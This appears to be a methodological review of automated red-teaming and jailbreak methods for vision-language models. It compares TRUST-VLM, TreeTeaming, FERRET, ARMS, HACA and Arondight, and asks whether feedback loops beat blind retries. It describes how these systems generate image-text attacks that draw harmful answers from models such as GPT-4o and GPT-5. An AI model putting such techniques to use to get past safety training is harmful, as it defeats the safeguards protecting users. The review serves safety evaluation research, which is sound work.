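The success rate stayed high when Chen and colleagues varied the 0.75 threshold. They reasonably take this as a sign that the method works without careful tuning. But a different threshold should let through different advice, so the choice of advice may hardly matter. Nearly every setting may also end up close to the maximum success rate when up to 50 refinements are allowed, which would hide differences in how quickly they get there.

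Chen and colleagues report that a successful case took an average of 70 seconds for writing the text, 6 seconds for making the image, and 0.4 seconds for producing the feedback. These may instead be times per attempt, because six seconds is about right for a single image, and a case with several refinements needs several images. If so, a case with five refinements takes nearly eight minutes, and a case that fails after 50 takes more than an hour. Either way, feedback accounts for only about 0.5% of the time, so it would be worth keeping even if it helped only slightly.

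### How far would blind retries get?

Suppose that the attacker model ignores every failure and writes a new pair for the same activity each time. Each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance of succeeding at least once in a first attempt and 10 retries is 1 − 0.8^11, or 91%. The first success takes an average of 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 attempts, which means four refinements. Blind retries with a modest success rate would therefore come close to both of Chen and colleagues' main results.

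They wouldn't level off at 95%, however, because at p = 20%, at least one of 51 attempts would almost always succeed. For the curve to flatten earlier, some activities must be much harder than others. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) makes a similar point about repeated attempts at maths problems and jailbreaking prompts. It finds the exponential pattern that the formula predicts on any one task, while the average over many tasks depends on how their individual success rates are distributed.

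The last column of this table uses an invented mixture, where 90% of activities have a success rate of 30% per attempt and the other 10% have a rate of 1%:

| Attempts | Every activity at 20% | Mixture of easy and hard activities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 27% |
| 3 | 49% | 59% |
| 6 | 74% | 80% |
| 11 | 91% | 89% |
| 51 | Over 99.9% | 94% |

With the mixture, the success rate rises quickly to about 89% after 10 refinements and improves little after that. Successful cases need about three refinements on average. The mixture uses no feedback, so a curve of this shape can't show that feedback works.

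Chouldechova and colleagues found that blind retries can work surprisingly well. They sent 160 supposedly harmful text prompts, unchanged, to Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model and sampled 50 answers to each at a high temperature. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the prompts. In an earlier study, 17 attack methods each got about 50 attempts on the same model. The best method reached 88%, and many of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that anyone who reports the best of many attempts should show that the method beats repeated sampling.

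They also tested 100 other prompts, and the results help explain why variety matters. Raising the temperature left the success rate of a single attempt at about 20%, except at the highest settings, but it increased the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts. Many prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small one, and a small chance adds up over many attempts. In TRUST-VLM, the randomness comes from the attacker model, whose high temperature makes successive versions differ a lot. This variety probably helps retries in the same way, with or without advice.

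### Every retry also tests the judges

The same formula applies to the judges' mistakes. If they wrongly flag 2% of harmless answers, a target model that never gives a harmful answer will still appear to fail in 20% of cases after 11 attempts and 64% after 51. These figures assume that the errors are independent, and real errors often aren't. But false alarms are more common with two judges than with one, and the program stops at the first one.

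Successes that come after many refinements are the least reliable, because the easy activities have already dropped out. Suppose each attempt at the remaining activities has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the judges wrongly flag 2% of the harmless answers. About two in three recorded successes will then be mistakes. Someone who can check only some of the successes should start with those that took the most refinements.

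### Does feedback help in other loops?

Chen and colleagues credit feedback for TRUST-VLM's 95% success rate on LLaVA-1.5. Their evidence is a comparison with zero refinements, but that setting removes both the feedback and the retries, so the attacker model gets one attempt instead of up to 51. The appendices report results for 5, 10, 20 and 50 refinements on four open models and statistics on the labels, but no test of retries without feedback.

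Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) ran that test on harmless tasks in *iFlip*. They had a language model edit short texts until a classifier changed its decision, for example from "positive review" to "negative review". Much like in TRUST-VLM, the model writes a first draft, which is checked and rewritten if it fails. They also ran the loop with no feedback, and with random feedback that named arbitrary words as the important ones. The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 eventually succeeded. In the last two columns, the classifier judged whether a premise entailed a hypothesis, and the model could edit one of them.

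| Feedback | Film reviews | News topics | Editing the premise | Editing the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 74.2% | 50.8% | 77.8% |
| Random words | 97.0% | 79.4% | 67.2% | 76.4% |
| The classifier's confidence | 96.4% | 78.4% | 66.0% | 82.6% |
| Written criticism | 98.4% | 73.5% | 63.8% | 77.0% |

For premises, fewer than 30% of first attempts worked. Retries without feedback raised this to about 51%, and feedback made of random words raised it to 67%, slightly more than either kind of real feedback. These results support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that feedback generally helps, but much of the benefit came from giving the model any message at all, perhaps because a new message makes it change its rewrite more. The classifier's confidence clearly beat random feedback only for hypotheses.

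Research on computer code also suggests that repair helps little when feedback is weak. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) compared repairing faulty programs with writing new ones, using the same total number of programs. When GPT-4 wrote 10 programs and repaired each failure once, it solved 1.05 times as many problems as it did without repair. When it wrote two and repaired each failure up to 10 times, it solved 0.97 times as many. Better feedback made a larger difference. When GPT-4 explained the errors itself, 33.3% of the repaired programs passed, compared with 52.6% when people explained them.

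TRUST-VLM is closer to the arrangement that did worse, since it starts from one pair and rewrites it up to 50 times. It might do better if the attacker model wrote several different pairs for each activity and refined each once or twice. Code differs from red-teaming in many ways, so the comparison is only a reason to try this.

Some results favour feedback. *PCGRLLM* (2025), on generating game content, compared rewrites made with no feedback, general advice and advice specific to the result. It reports some gain from general advice and a larger one from specific advice. In *AutoRedTeamer* (2025), a red-teaming system's success rate fell by 26 percentage points when it could no longer use its record of which attacks had worked. That record covers many tests, while TRUST-VLM's advice concerns a single failed pair. Richer feedback is probably available too, since *The Target Agent Is Its Own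 Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) finds that a target model can accurately diagnose why an attack on it failed.

These results suggest that specific, accurate feedback can help, while vague feedback may do little more than prompt another attempt. TRUST-VLM's advice looks closer to vague feedback, because most of the analysis labels pass regardless of what the target model did. Retries may therefore account for most of its gain, though nobody has measured this.

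### Controls that would separate feedback from retries

A tester could find out by running the same list of activities under four conditions. In every condition, each activity would start from the same failed pair and get the same number of further attempts.

| Condition | What the attacker model receives | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh pair | The activity and the original examples | The effect of trying again |
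| Plain rewrite | The failed pair and an instruction to rewrite it | The effect of starting from the failed pair, compared with a fresh pair |
| Borrowed advice | The failed pair and advice selected for a different failure | The effect of having any advice, compared with a plain rewrite |
| Matched advice | The failed pair and advice selected for this failure | The effect of information from this answer, compared with borrowed advice |

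The plain rewrite matters because TRUST-VLM uses different instructions for first drafts and refinements, and the new instructions alone could change the success rate. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) uses a similar control when testing whether users' comments improve a model's answers. It compares a second rewrite made with the comment to one made without it, so both take the same effort.

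TRUST-VLM's advice could help even if it had nothing to do with the latest answer, because the people who wrote it knew something about what makes a test case succeed. The tester can check this with borrowed advice, which was selected for a different answer. In the kitchen example, the tester could give the attacker model the advice selected after a refusal to explain ice cream. If the crumble pair improved as much as it did with its own advice, the loop wouldn't need the classifier, and the tester could put all the advice into the first prompt.

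The tester should compare the conditions after each attempt, especially the first few. If one condition succeeds 20% of the time per attempt and another 30%, their cumulative success rates will be 49% and 66% after three attempts, and 91% and 98% after 11. After 51 attempts, both will be almost 100%, and the tester will no longer see a useful difference between them.

Chen and colleagues could get a first indication from their existing test records by calculating the share of remaining cases that succeeded at each attempt. With blind retries, this share can only stay level or fall, apart from chance, because the easier activities succeed first and leave the harder ones. In the mixture above, it falls from 27.1% at the first attempt to 26.1% at the second. A clear rise at the second attempt would mean that rewriting a failed pair works better than blind retries. The four conditions would still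 be necessary to find out whether the advice or the new instructions were responsible.

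## How else can an attacker learn from the target model?

TRUST-VLM uses the target model's answer to repair one test case, then starts the next activity with the same eight examples as before. Other methods keep what they learn for longer, in the attacker model's weights, the history of a conversation, a log of past attempts or a collection of strategies. The choice affects which weaknesses a method can find and how many queries it needs.

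### Learning from a reward

Hong and colleagues trained an attacker model with rewards for success and novelty. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Arondight*, adapted this to VLMs by adding a term for the picture. The attacker model writes a text x to go with an image I, and its reward is

R = harm − β · KL − λ₀ · log π(x) + λ₁ · S₁(x) + λ₂ · S₂(x) + λ₃ · cos(I, x)

The first term is the judge's score for the target model's answer, and the next four do much the same as in Hong and colleagues' method. The last term is higher when the text and the image are about the same thing. With a picture of apple crumble, a text about baked fruit would score higher on this term than one about ice cream.

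An image generator, which is not part of this training, produces ten pictures for each harm category, and the program pairs them with the texts at random. A text that the attacker model wrote to suit one picture may therefore be paired with another.

Li and colleagues describe Arondight as following a fixed procedure, and credit TRUST-VLM with introducing a closed loop. "Fixed" is accurate for the image half of Arondight, which gets no feedback, but not for the text half, where the judge's scores are used to train the attacker model. Those scores provide limited information, because a refusal and a vague answer can both score low. TRUST-VLM's labels are meant to distinguish the two.

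Arondight succeeded on 84.5% of tests against GPT-4, averaged over 14 categories. Liu and colleagues ran each prompt ten times and scored it by the most toxic answer, so the rate for a single answer would be lower. They then replaced one half of the test cases at a time:

| Text | Image | Success rate on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| From the attacker model | Harmful | 84.5% |
| Harmless | Harmful | 63.0% |
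| From the attacker model | Ordinary | 34.2% |

(The paper compares the last two figures with 87.2%, which is the average from a different test with three linked questions. The category figures in the same row average 84.5%.)

These are three of the four conditions needed to isolate a joint effect. The missing condition pairs a harmless text with an ordinary image, which should almost never produce a harmful answer. If its rate is zero, two independent effects would together succeed 1 − 0.37 × 0.658 = 76% of the time. The actual rate is about nine points higher, so text and image may interact somewhat, but independent effects could account for most of the success. In the privacy category, the harmful images seem to have made the attack less effective, since the attacker model's texts succeeded 56% of the time with ordinary images and 44% with harmful ones.

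The replacement test leaves the training in place, so it doesn't show how much the attacker model gained from the reward. Measuring that gain would require a comparison with the same model before training.

### Learning within a conversation

In a conversation, the attacker model can see how far the target model went before refusing and build on that in the next message. MM-Plan, by contrast, writes all its turns in advance. IDEATOR, a 2025 method, uses one VLM to attack another over repeated queries. *A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that IDEATOR succeeded on 64.6% of 350 harmful requests to GPT-5, with a limit of ten queries per request.

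A conversation normally teaches the attacker model nothing about the next one, because the history ends with it. Mehrabi, Albiero and colleagues (2026), in *FERRET*, added a memory that lasts. FERRET comes from Meta and shares its first author with FLIRT. It works like this:

1. The attacker model receives a rule to test, a strategy and three examples. It also receives a sample of its own earlier opening messages, each labelled as a success or a failure.
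2. It writes a new opening message as text, with tags around the parts that should become pictures. A toolkit produces the pictures.
3. The target model answers, the judge rates the answer, and the program adds the opening message and its label to the log.
4. The attacker model reads the conversation so far and writes the next message. It can use one of the strategies it was given or make up a new one.
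5. After three turns, the program saves the conversation, clears the history and starts again.

The label in the log depends only on the first answer. If the kitchen assistant refuses an opening question about a crumble but gives the recipe two messages later, the log still lists that opening as a failure. The attacker model therefore learns from FERRET's memory to write messages that work immediately, which may not be the ones that start the most productive conversations.

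Mehrabi, Albiero and colleagues compared FERRET with FLIRT, which learns from past successes but sends single messages, and GOAT, which holds conversations but has no memory of earlier ones. They gave all three the same image and text strategies. They measured diversity as the average cosine distance between test cases, using vectors that combine text and image.

| Target model | Measure | FLIRT | GOAT | FERRET |
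|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Success rate | 12.8% | 18.1% | 21.7% |
| | Diversity | 0.266 | 0.226 | 0.252 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Success rate | 9.8% | 13.8% | 15.3% |
| | Diversity | 0.262 | 0.221 | 0.250 |
| GPT-4o | Success rate | 12.1% | 15.2% | 18.7% |
| | Diversity | 0.266 | 0.217 | 0.254 |

FERRET beat GOAT on both measures for every target, which suggests that the memory helps. The gap in success on Claude is small. With 3,900 test cases per method, two equally good methods would differ by that much about 6% of the time. This would happen more often if the results within a run depend on each other, as they do when each opening draws on earlier ones.

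FERRET's advantage over FLIRT comes mostly from exchanging several messages with the target. When Mehrabi, Albiero and colleagues limited FERRET to one message on Maverick, its success rate fell to 13.7%, compared with 12.8% for FLIRT. That difference could easily be due to chance. FERRET's diversity score was 0.275, slightly above FLIRT's.

Conversations also take more messages per success. By the judge's ratings, 300 separate messages to Maverick would produce about 41 successes, a 13.7% success rate, while 100 conversations of three messages each would produce about 22. A tester who wants as many harmful answers as possible would apparently do better with single messages, although conversations can reveal failures that no single message would.

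The human ratings reverse that result. Trained raters found violations in 27.4% of 1,000 FERRET conversations with Maverick, but in only 6% of 250 of its single messages. At those rates, the 300 separate messages would produce 18 successes and the 100 conversations 27. The automatic judge, Llama Guard, apparently counts too many successes among single messages and too few among conversations. The human and automatic ratings agree on which method did better but not on how often either one succeeded, although Mehrabi, Albiero and colleagues say that the ratings align.

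The raters also found violations in 12 of 250 FLIRT messages (4.8%). FERRET had 15 cases, so these counts are no evidence that either is better.

### Which past attempts are worth showing?

FERRET's main results use a random sample from the log, with successes and failures both labelled. The attacker model has instructions to imitate the successes and avoid the failures. Mehrabi, Albiero and colleagues also tried showing it only one kind:

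| Earlier openings shown | Success rate on Maverick |
|---|---|
| Successes only | 33.0% |
| Random mixture | 21.7% |
| Failures only | 16.2% |

The mixture probably did poorly because it contained so few successes. If about 14% of openings work, as in the single-message test, a random sample of five will contain fewer than one success on average. A fairer test of learning from contrast would use equal numbers of successes and failures.

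Remembering only failures may be worse than having no memory. GOAT, which had no memory, reached 18.1% on the same model, although it differs from FERRET in other ways. The attacker model can learn what to avoid from a list of refused questions, but it still has to guess what would work.

The experiment reports no diversity scores, so the rise from 21.7% to 33.0% in the best setting could mean that FERRET found more weaknesses or that it returned more often to the same ones. An attacker model that sees only its successes may repeat them, as FLIRT did when its scoring rule counted only success. Until someone measures diversity, the random mixture may still be the better choice for a red team.

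### TreeTeaming: learning why a strategy fails

A log of messages doesn't show whether an attack failed because the idea was bad or because it was badly carried out. TreeTeaming, which Li and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, tries to distinguish the two by keeping records for each strategy.

The records form a tree. Its root is the general aim of the test, its branches are broad categories of strategy, and each leaf is a specific strategy that can produce many test cases. For every leaf, the program stores the success rate, the number of times it has refined the strategy, and the most common reason for failure.

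A language model called the orchestrator starts the tree from one example, with three to six leaves in up to three categories. A second language model, the actuator, turns each strategy into image and text pairs, using 11 tools to generate, edit or combine pictures. The program tries each strategy on 50 questions chosen at random from a set of 500.

Feedback then works in two loops. In the first, when a test case fails, a language model reads the target's answer and classifies the failure, for example as a refusal or as an answer with too little harmful content. The actuator uses this classification to repair the test case, in at most five attempts. In the second, the program looks at all the failures of one strategy together and finds the main reason for them, which the orchestrator uses to rewrite the strategy. TRUST-VLM has a loop similar to the first.

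Suppose one strategy for testing the kitchen assistant shows it dishes half covered by a cloth. If a single test fails because the cloth hides too much, the actuator can move the cloth. If 40 of 50 tests fail because the assistant can't identify the dish, the orchestrator can change how the strategy presents dishes in general.

In each round the orchestrator either refines one existing strategy or adds a new one. It refines a strategy only if its success rate is above a threshold:

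threshold = max{0.4 × (1 − N ÷ 15), 0.1}

N is the number of strategies so far, and the tree can hold at most 15. The program takes the strategies in order of success and refines the first one above the threshold, but it can refine each strategy only twice. If none qualifies, the orchestrator adds a strategy.

Suppose the kitchen tester's tree has five strategies, with success rates of 50%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 0%. The threshold is 0.4 × (1 − 5/15) = 27%, so only the best two qualify. Once the orchestrator has refined each of them twice, it adds new strategies. If these all fail, the threshold drops to 19% by the time the tree has eight strategies, and the 20% strategy qualifies for refinement too. The orchestrator therefore looks for strong strategies first and improves weaker ones later.

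The starting value of 0.4 doesn't seem to matter much. Raising it to 0.8 lowered the success rate on the open model Gemma 3 from 92.0% to 89.6%, a difference of 12 questions out of 500. Replacing an old strategy with its refined version is riskier, because Li and colleagues describe no step that restores the old version if the new one does worse.

### Does the tree help?

Li and colleagues replaced the tree with a flat list, which gave the orchestrator all the existing strategies but no categories. Performance fell most on GPT-4o, from 87.6% to 71.8%. It fell less on Gemma 3 (from 92.0% to 87.8%) and Qwen2.5-VL-32B (from 96.4% to 94.8%), where there was less room to improve.

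The categories are a plausible cause, since they push the orchestrator to try a different kind of strategy. But the paper gives only one success rate for each design on each model, and a search that happens to find one strong strategy early can do better on hundreds of questions. Running several searches with each design would show how much of the 16-point gap on GPT-4o comes from the tree.

The actuator, which carries out the strategies, seems to matter more than the orchestrator, which invents them. Replacing the actuator with a stronger model, Qwen3-Max, raised the success rate on Qwen3-VL-235B from 76.4% to 85.2%. Using Qwen3-Max as the orchestrator instead raised it only to 80.6%. Neither change made much difference on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

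Li and colleagues had a person label 200 cases to assess the small VLM that checks whether each pair follows its strategy. The checker wrongly rejected 3 of the 173 good cases but caught only 12 of the 27 bad ones.

With the checker on, the success rate on GPT-4o rose from 78.8% to 87.6%. Some of the rise may come from leaving out the rejected cases, which succeeded only 14.6% of the time, rather than from better test cases. This alone would account for the whole rise if the checker rejected 12% of cases, but in the labelled sample it rejected 7.5%.

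The most informative experiment uses the results of a search on one model to test another. Li and colleagues ran the search on DeepSeek-VL, a weakly protected open model. They first sent the finished test cases to GPT-4o, and 18.8% succeeded. They then gave the actuator only the strategies from that search and let it write and repair new test cases for GPT-4o, of which 81.6% succeeded.

The two figures aren't quite comparable, because only the second method could adapt its test cases to GPT-4o. Still, the 81.6% is only six points below the full search on GPT-4o and ten points above the flat list, which also learned from GPT-4o directly. Most of what TreeTeaming learns about strategies is apparently not specific to the model it learned from.

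### ARMS: a memory for each kind of risk

TreeTeaming writes its own strategies, while *ARMS* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind TRUST-VLM) uses an agent that chooses among 17 strategies prepared by people, 11 of them new. The strategies are separate programs, so a tester can add another without changing the rest. The agent, which runs on GPT-4o, can apply several in a row to the same test case, send the result to the target model, read the judge's verdict and try again. It has 30 turns for each request, each of which can be an edit or a query.

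Its memory is a grid with one cell for each combination of risk category and strategy. Each cell holds one past attempt, and a new attempt replaces it only if the judge gives the new one a higher harm score. For the kitchen assistant, one cell might hold the best attempt about cakes that used a diagram. All attempts with cake diagrams share that cell, so a strategy that works often can't crowd out the others. FERRET's log doesn't limit how many attempts it keeps for each combination.

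When a new request comes in, the agent retrieves the three stored attempts most similar to it in category and content. Sometimes it ignores the memory so that it can explore. For request number i, the probability of this is

ε = 0.1 + 0.9 × e^(−(i − 1))

The chance that the agent works without memory is 100% for the first request, 43% for the second, 22% for the third and 12% for the fifth. Chen, Liu and colleagues say this schedule lets the agent explore broadly before it relies on memory, but in their main test of 60 requests, it would work without memory for only about seven. The grid probably adds more variety than the schedule does.

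On those 60 requests, ARMS scored 95.2% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This is the average of the judge's scores, which run from 0 to 1, so it isn't exactly the share of requests that succeeded. Without any retrieved attempts, the score was 89.4%. When Chen, Liu and colleagues set the schedule so that the agent always explored, the score was 86.0%. Both settings leave the agent without memory, so the 3.4-point difference roughly indicates how much results vary from run to run. Memory seems to add between six and nine points, probably a real but modest gain. Retrieving seven attempts instead of three lowered the score to 85.6%, no better than having no memory.

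To check whether ARMS only picks the best strategy for each request, the team applied every strategy to every request and kept the highest score. This reached 84.0%. ARMS did better, so combining and revising strategies appears to work better than choosing among them. The extra attempts may explain part of the difference, since ARMS has up to 30 turns and can respond to the judge. Giving each strategy as many retries as ARMS would settle this.

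ARMS also produced more varied test cases than the three methods the team compared it with. It scored 0.42 for diversity, and the next best method scored 0.29.

### Combining small techniques

Zhao and colleagues break strategies down further. Their method, HACA, has a library of 30 techniques, half for text and half for images. In each half, five techniques change how the content is arranged, five change how it presents its purpose, and five change the symbols or pixels. A language model is instructed to pick one technique from each of the six groups, out of 5⁶ = 15,625 possible combinations, and to choose techniques that support each other. Two other models then produce the text and the picture, so no technique needs its own program.

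HACA sends up to ten queries per request and stops at the first success. Against GPT-5 it succeeded on 97.7% of 350 requests, with an average of 1.9 queries.

Zhao and colleagues call their technique selector "history-aware", but their formula for it takes only the request and the library as inputs. If the formula is complete, the method simply retries without using feedback from earlier failures. The results fit that reading. With a 53% chance of success on each attempt, the first success would take 1.9 attempts on average, and ten attempts would almost always be enough. HACA's success would then come from a strong library and a good first choice, and the attacker would learn only when to stop from the target model.

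An experiment on the 50 requests about illegal activities tests the two halves separately:

| Techniques used | Success rate on GPT-5 | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | Not given |
| Image only | 24% | 8.7 |
| Text only | 94% | 2.4 |
| Both | 100% | 1.9 |

The text techniques accounted for nearly all of the success here, whereas in Arondight the images mattered more. The image-only condition was at a disadvantage because the harmful request stayed in the text in plain words. If the text and image techniques worked independently, the expected success rate for both together would be 95%, and the actual result is only two or three requests higher. When almost every attack succeeds, the number of queries is a more useful measure, and it suggests that adding the image techniques saves about one query in five.

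### What the methods store, find and cost

| Method | What it stores | What it can find | Limit on queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUST-VLM | Nothing between activities | New subjects and wording within one strategy | 51 per activity |
| Arondight | The text attacker's weights | New wording | One per test, or three linked questions, besides training |
| FERRET | Labelled openings and the current conversation | New openings, and possibly new strategies | Three per conversation |
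| TreeTeaming | Up to 15 strategies, with success rates and reasons for failure | New strategies | Five per question for each strategy |
| ARMS | The best attempt for each risk and strategy | New sequences of 17 prepared strategies | 30 per request |
| HACA | Nothing, if its formula is complete | New combinations of 30 known techniques | Ten per request |

The limits in the last column count different things. Li and colleagues say TreeTeaming is about ten times as efficient as TRUST-VLM and Arondight because it makes five attempts per test case, while they say the other two need 50. But each test case pairs one question with one strategy, so a question that goes through all 15 strategies can get 75 attempts. At the end of a search, the program evaluates every strategy on all 500 questions, which takes at least 7,500 attempts with 15 strategies. The whole process takes an average of 11.75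 hours per target model, or 6.8 hours with strategies from an earlier search.

Reward training requires querying the target model throughout, and Arondight's figure of one query per test doesn't count these training queries. They take only computing time for a developer testing a model on its own computers, but an outsider has to pay for each one. A company that watches for suspicious accounts may also notice thousands of refused requests.

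FERRET and TreeTeaming are the only methods in the table that can add strategies they weren't given. FERRET's main results don't separate the invented strategies from the supplied ones, so they don't show whether the invented ones helped. The evidence for TreeTeaming is better, since it started from one example and finished with strategies that worked on several models. ARMS and HACA depend on what people already know, but this can still be effective. In HACA, a tester with a good library needed fewer than two queries per request to get past GPT-5's defences.

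After retraining a model, a developer can use a library to check quickly whether the known techniques still work. If they all fail, a slower search for new strategies becomes worthwhile.

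## Do joint methods outperform earlier ones, and can the figures be compared?

Joint methods usually beat earlier methods in the papers that introduce them, often by a wide margin. But most of these comparisons also change the requests, the number of attempts or the judge, so they can't show that varying image and text together caused the improvement. In the largest comparison, the best method on GPT-4o varies only the image.

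### TRUST-VLM against two static benchmarks

Chen and colleagues compared TRUST-VLM with test cases from two static benchmarks, JailBreakV-28K and RTVLM. The target was the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5.

| Source of test cases | Success rate | Text diversity | Image diversity | Toxic text | Toxic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTVLM | 24% | 0.55 | 0.52 | 25.33% | 58.17% |
| JailBreakV-28K | 72% | 0.81 | 0.44 | 5.33% | 57.67% |
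| TRUST-VLM | 95% | 0.88 | 0.50 | 11.67% | 51.00% |

The differences in success rate are too large to be due to chance. TRUST-VLM also has the most varied text and the fewest toxic images, although RTVLM's images are slightly more varied and JailBreakV-28K's text is less toxic.

All three sources used the same target model and the same two judges, but each benchmark case had one attempt, while TRUST-VLM could rewrite a failed case up to 50 times. More attempts would raise the benchmarks' success rates too. If JailBreakV-28K's attacks succeeded independently, trying two on each request would raise its success rate from 72% to 92%, and trying three would raise it to 98%. A fairer comparison for the 72% is TRUST-VLM's success rate without rewrites. That rate is below 95%, because success rises quickly over the first few rewrites, so TRUST-VLM's lead would shrink and might even reverse.

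The requests differed as well. Chen and colleagues took 600 pairs from RTVLM, including 200 jailbreaks, 200 pairs about politics and 200 about race. *Red Teaming Visual Language Models* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, labels some of its questions as safe to answer. If only the jailbreak pairs could draw a harmful answer, the highest possible success rate would be 33%. The 24% may therefore reflect the choice of questions more than the quality of the attacks.

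JailBreakV-28K mainly tests text attacks, although every case includes an image. In *JailBreakV*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) generated 89,940 text attacks, tried them on eight language models, and kept the 5,000 that worked on the most models. They paired each attack separately with four images: a blank image, random noise, an unrelated photograph and a generated picture of the topic. This made 20,000 test cases, and the attacks worked with all four kinds of image. The other 8,000 cases use two methods that put the request or its subject into the image.

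Chen and colleagues describe the benchmark as having 8,000 pairs and five attack methods. The number of pairs matches the image-based part, but the number of methods matches the whole set, so it isn't clear which of the two they sampled. The high text diversity of 0.81 suggests the sample included many text attacks, since one of the two image-based methods uses the same text every time. If so, the 72% success rate mostly reflects text attacks with images attached.

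### HADES and Arondight

HADES changes both the text and the image, so it is not a single-modality baseline. It starts with a harmful written request, rewrites the text to point to the image, and creates an image that carries the harmful content (*Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*, 2024).

In Chen and colleagues' tests, HADES succeeded 100% of the time and TRUST-VLM 99%, which is no real difference. TRUST-VLM's images were more varied than those of HADES (0.50 against 0.32), but its text was slightly less varied (0.88 against 0.91), so the results only partly support Chen and colleagues' claim that it significantly improves prompt diversity. TRUST-VLM's clearest advantage is its much lower input toxicity.

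Li and colleagues also ran HADES on the same version of LLaVA-1.5 for their TreeTeaming paper. They measured a success rate of 78.27% and a text diversity of 0.47, while Chen and colleagues measured 100% and 0.91. Chen and colleagues ran the HADES code with its default settings, whereas Li and colleagues used ready-made test cases from the HADES developers. This difference in setup apparently changed the baseline's success rate by 22 points, about as much as the gap between TRUST-VLM and JailBreakV-28K.

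The comparison with Arondight involved no new runs of Arondight at all. Its developers had not released the code, so Chen and colleagues took its results from the original paper. They compared three harm categories on the model Qwen-VL:

| Method | Illegal activity | Adult content | Violent content | Text diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arondight | 82% | 35% | 92% | 0.58 |
| TRUST-VLM | 98% | 98% | 100% | 0.88 |

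TRUST-VLM's average lead is 29 points across the three categories and 12 points without adult content. Chen and colleagues call the comparison preliminary and say that both papers use the same metrics. But each team tested its own requests and set its own limit on attempts, so using the same metrics doesn't make their success rates comparable.

### Which average for GPT-4o?

Chen and colleagues also ran about 200 rounds of TRUST-VLM against GPT-4o, but tested no other method on that model. The success rates were 96.00% for illegal activity, 95.83% for violence, 75.56% for hate, 75.00% for harassment, 70.00% for self-harm and 56.25% for sexual content. They report an average of 82.04%, but the unweighted mean of these six figures is 78.1%.

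The stated average probably gives more weight to categories with more rounds. The categories don't seem to have had equal numbers of rounds, since a rate of 75.56% fits 34 successes in 45 rounds, while 95.83% fits 23 in 24 or 46 in 48. A weighted average is legitimate, but this one depends on how many rounds each category had. Another tester could find the same six rates with a different mix of rounds, report a different average, and wrongly conclude that the methods differed.

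### TreeTeaming's larger comparison

Li and colleagues compared TreeTeaming with direct requests, seven attacks and two red-teaming methods on 12 VLMs. These are some of the results, with a column for what each method varies:

| Method | What varies | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Nothing | 15.0% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| FigStep | Image | 42.2% | 11.0% | 3.4% | 0.0% |
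| JOOD | Image | 77.4% | 7.9% | 36.5% | 28.4% |
| MML | Image | 0.0% | 44.2% | 97.8% | 60.4% |
| HADES | Both | 78.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| SI-Attack | Both | 12.9% | 7.1% | 68.6% | 47.2% |
| TRUST-VLM | Both | 95.0% | Not tested | 82.0% | Not tested |
| TreeTeaming | Both | 100.0% | 78.0% | 87.6% | 61.6% |

TreeTeaming had the highest attack success rate on 11 of the 12 models. On GPT-4o, MML did ten points better, using a fixed text prompt. MML disguises text in an image and relies on the target model to restore it. It scored 0% on LLaVA-1.5 because that model can't restore the text and so failed to understand the request. The 0% is therefore not evidence of good safety training.

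Li and colleagues copied the TRUST-VLM row because they had no access to that code either. They say they used its results at five refinements, to match TreeTeaming's own limit, but at least two of the figures do not appear to be five-refinement results. The 95.00% for LLaVA-1.5 matches TRUST-VLM's headline result, and the 98.66% for Qwen-VL matches its average across the three categories in the comparison with Arondight. Li and colleagues give Arondight's rate on Qwen-VL as 58.36%, although it averaged 69.67% on those three categories. The TRUST-VLM and Arondight scores on Qwen-VL therefore seem to cover different sets of harms.

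Li and colleagues acknowledge that the limits for GPT-4o were unequal, with 50 refinements for TRUST-VLM and five for TreeTeaming. Their main table correctly gives TreeTeaming 87.60% and TRUST-VLM 82.04%, but their appendix swaps the two figures.

TreeTeaming's lower limit on attempts is also less strict than it looks. It applies to each strategy separately, so the attempts can total 75 per question, compared with TRUST-VLM's 51. Li and colleagues don't explain how they combine the strategies' results into one success rate, but the rate rises as they add strategies, which suggests that they count a question as a success if any strategy works.

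The other methods also had different limits on attempts. Li and colleagues ran each finished test case from FigStep, MML, HADES and two other methods five times, and counted it as a success if any answer was harmful. SI-Attack could make up to 20 queries. Some methods also faced different requests. TreeTeaming's tests used 500 questions, so any success rate on them must be a multiple of 0.2%. The 78.27% for HADES is not a multiple of 0.2%, but it fits 587 successes out of 750.

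The ranking on GPT-4o also depends on whether the model is defended. Li and colleagues added AdaShield, a defence that tells the model to check the image for signs of harm before answering. MML's success rate fell from 97.8% to 53.6%, while TreeTeaming's fell from 87.6% to 75.4%, which put TreeTeaming ahead.

### Does any comparison isolate the joint input?

None of these comparisons disables only the image half or the text half of a joint method while keeping the requests, number of attempts and judge the same. FigStep, JOOD and MML are single-modality in the sense that their text stays fixed, but they also differ from TreeTeaming in many other ways. The text attacks in JailBreakV-28K differ from TRUST-VLM in their requests and number of attempts. RTVLM consists of fixed image-text pairs, and HADES and Arondight vary both the image and the text.

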